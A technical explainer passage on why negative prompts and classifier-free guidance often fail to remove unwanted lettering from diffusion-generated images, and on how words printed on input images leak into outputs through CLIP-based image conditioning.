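An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Each prediction is a single number for how strongly it pushes the picture towards lettering, and w is 4.5, the scale that Wang and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the prediction is 0.5 for the prompt and 0.1 for the empty prompt, the result is 0.1 + 4.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.9. Replacing the empty prompt with the negative prompt "text", whose prediction is 0.8, gives 0.8 + 4.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.55, and the model moves away from lettering.

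Suppose the prompt is a slogan that pushes toward lettering with strength 0.9. With the same negative prompt, the result is 0.8 + 4.5 × 0.1 = 1.25. This is lower than the 3.7 produced with an empty prompt in place of the negative one, but the image still contains lettering. The subtraction reverses the push only if the negative prompt pushes toward lettering sufficiently more strongly than the prompt does. The subtraction also removes other things the model associates with text, such as signs and posters, which the user may want to keep.

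At w = 1 the negative term disappears. Wang and colleagues ran their four-step version of Stable Diffusion at this scale, as developers often do with fast generators to avoid computing a second prediction. They ran FLUX.1-dev without classifier-free guidance because that model takes the guidance strength as an input, so there is no empty prompt to replace with a negative one.

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that negative prompts could not remove offensive text that generators had copied from their prompts. Safe Diffusion, which steers image generation away from inappropriate content, also failed. This was a hard test because the original prompt still included the words that the negative prompt was meant to suppress, so unrequested lettering might be easier to remove. The paper's method, which intervenes in the small part of the model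 responsible for text, replaced the words and left the rest of the picture mostly unchanged.

For slogans, rewriting the prompt to describe a scene looks more promising, because none of Wang and colleagues' descriptive prompts produced repeated words. However, they did not test descriptions of the same ideas as the slogans.

### Words that come in with an input image

Some generators take a picture as well as a prompt, for instance to repaint a portrait in another style. If the picture reaches the generator through CLIP, so does any writing on it. In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed words on 1,000 portraits and asked four generators for the look of a faded 35mm photograph. One was a DALL-E 2-type generator. The others were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, each fitted with IP-Adapter, a component that feeds an image's CLIP features into a diffusion model.

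When "hat" was printed four times, the average CLIP similarity between the output and the printed word, multiplied by 100, rose from 17.36 with clean portraits to 22.61. A rise of that size multiplies the odds of a "hat" caption by about 190. "Flower" and "glasses" had similar effects, while adjectives such as "tired" and verbs such as "cry" raised the score by only about 1 to 2 points. The word's position hardly mattered, but its legibility did, since the smallest lettering had no effect and faint lettering had little.

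CLIP similarity rises whether an output shows a hat or just the word "hat" copied from the input. The example pictures show that a word's meaning can change the output, but the averages may mix the two effects, so the result is hard to compare with the apple test, in which the decoder never drew the iPod. Adding a hat to a portrait may also be an easier change than replacing the main object. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how the meaning of text that a user asks a generator to write can affect the surrounding scene. They avoid this measurement problem by masking all writing before they check the rest of the picture.

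In Cheng and colleagues' test, beginning the prompt with "ignore text" made almost no difference. This would be expected if the word is already part of the image's CLIP features before the generator combines them with the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, which takes an input picture as compressed pixels instead of CLIP features, was less sensitive to the printed words.
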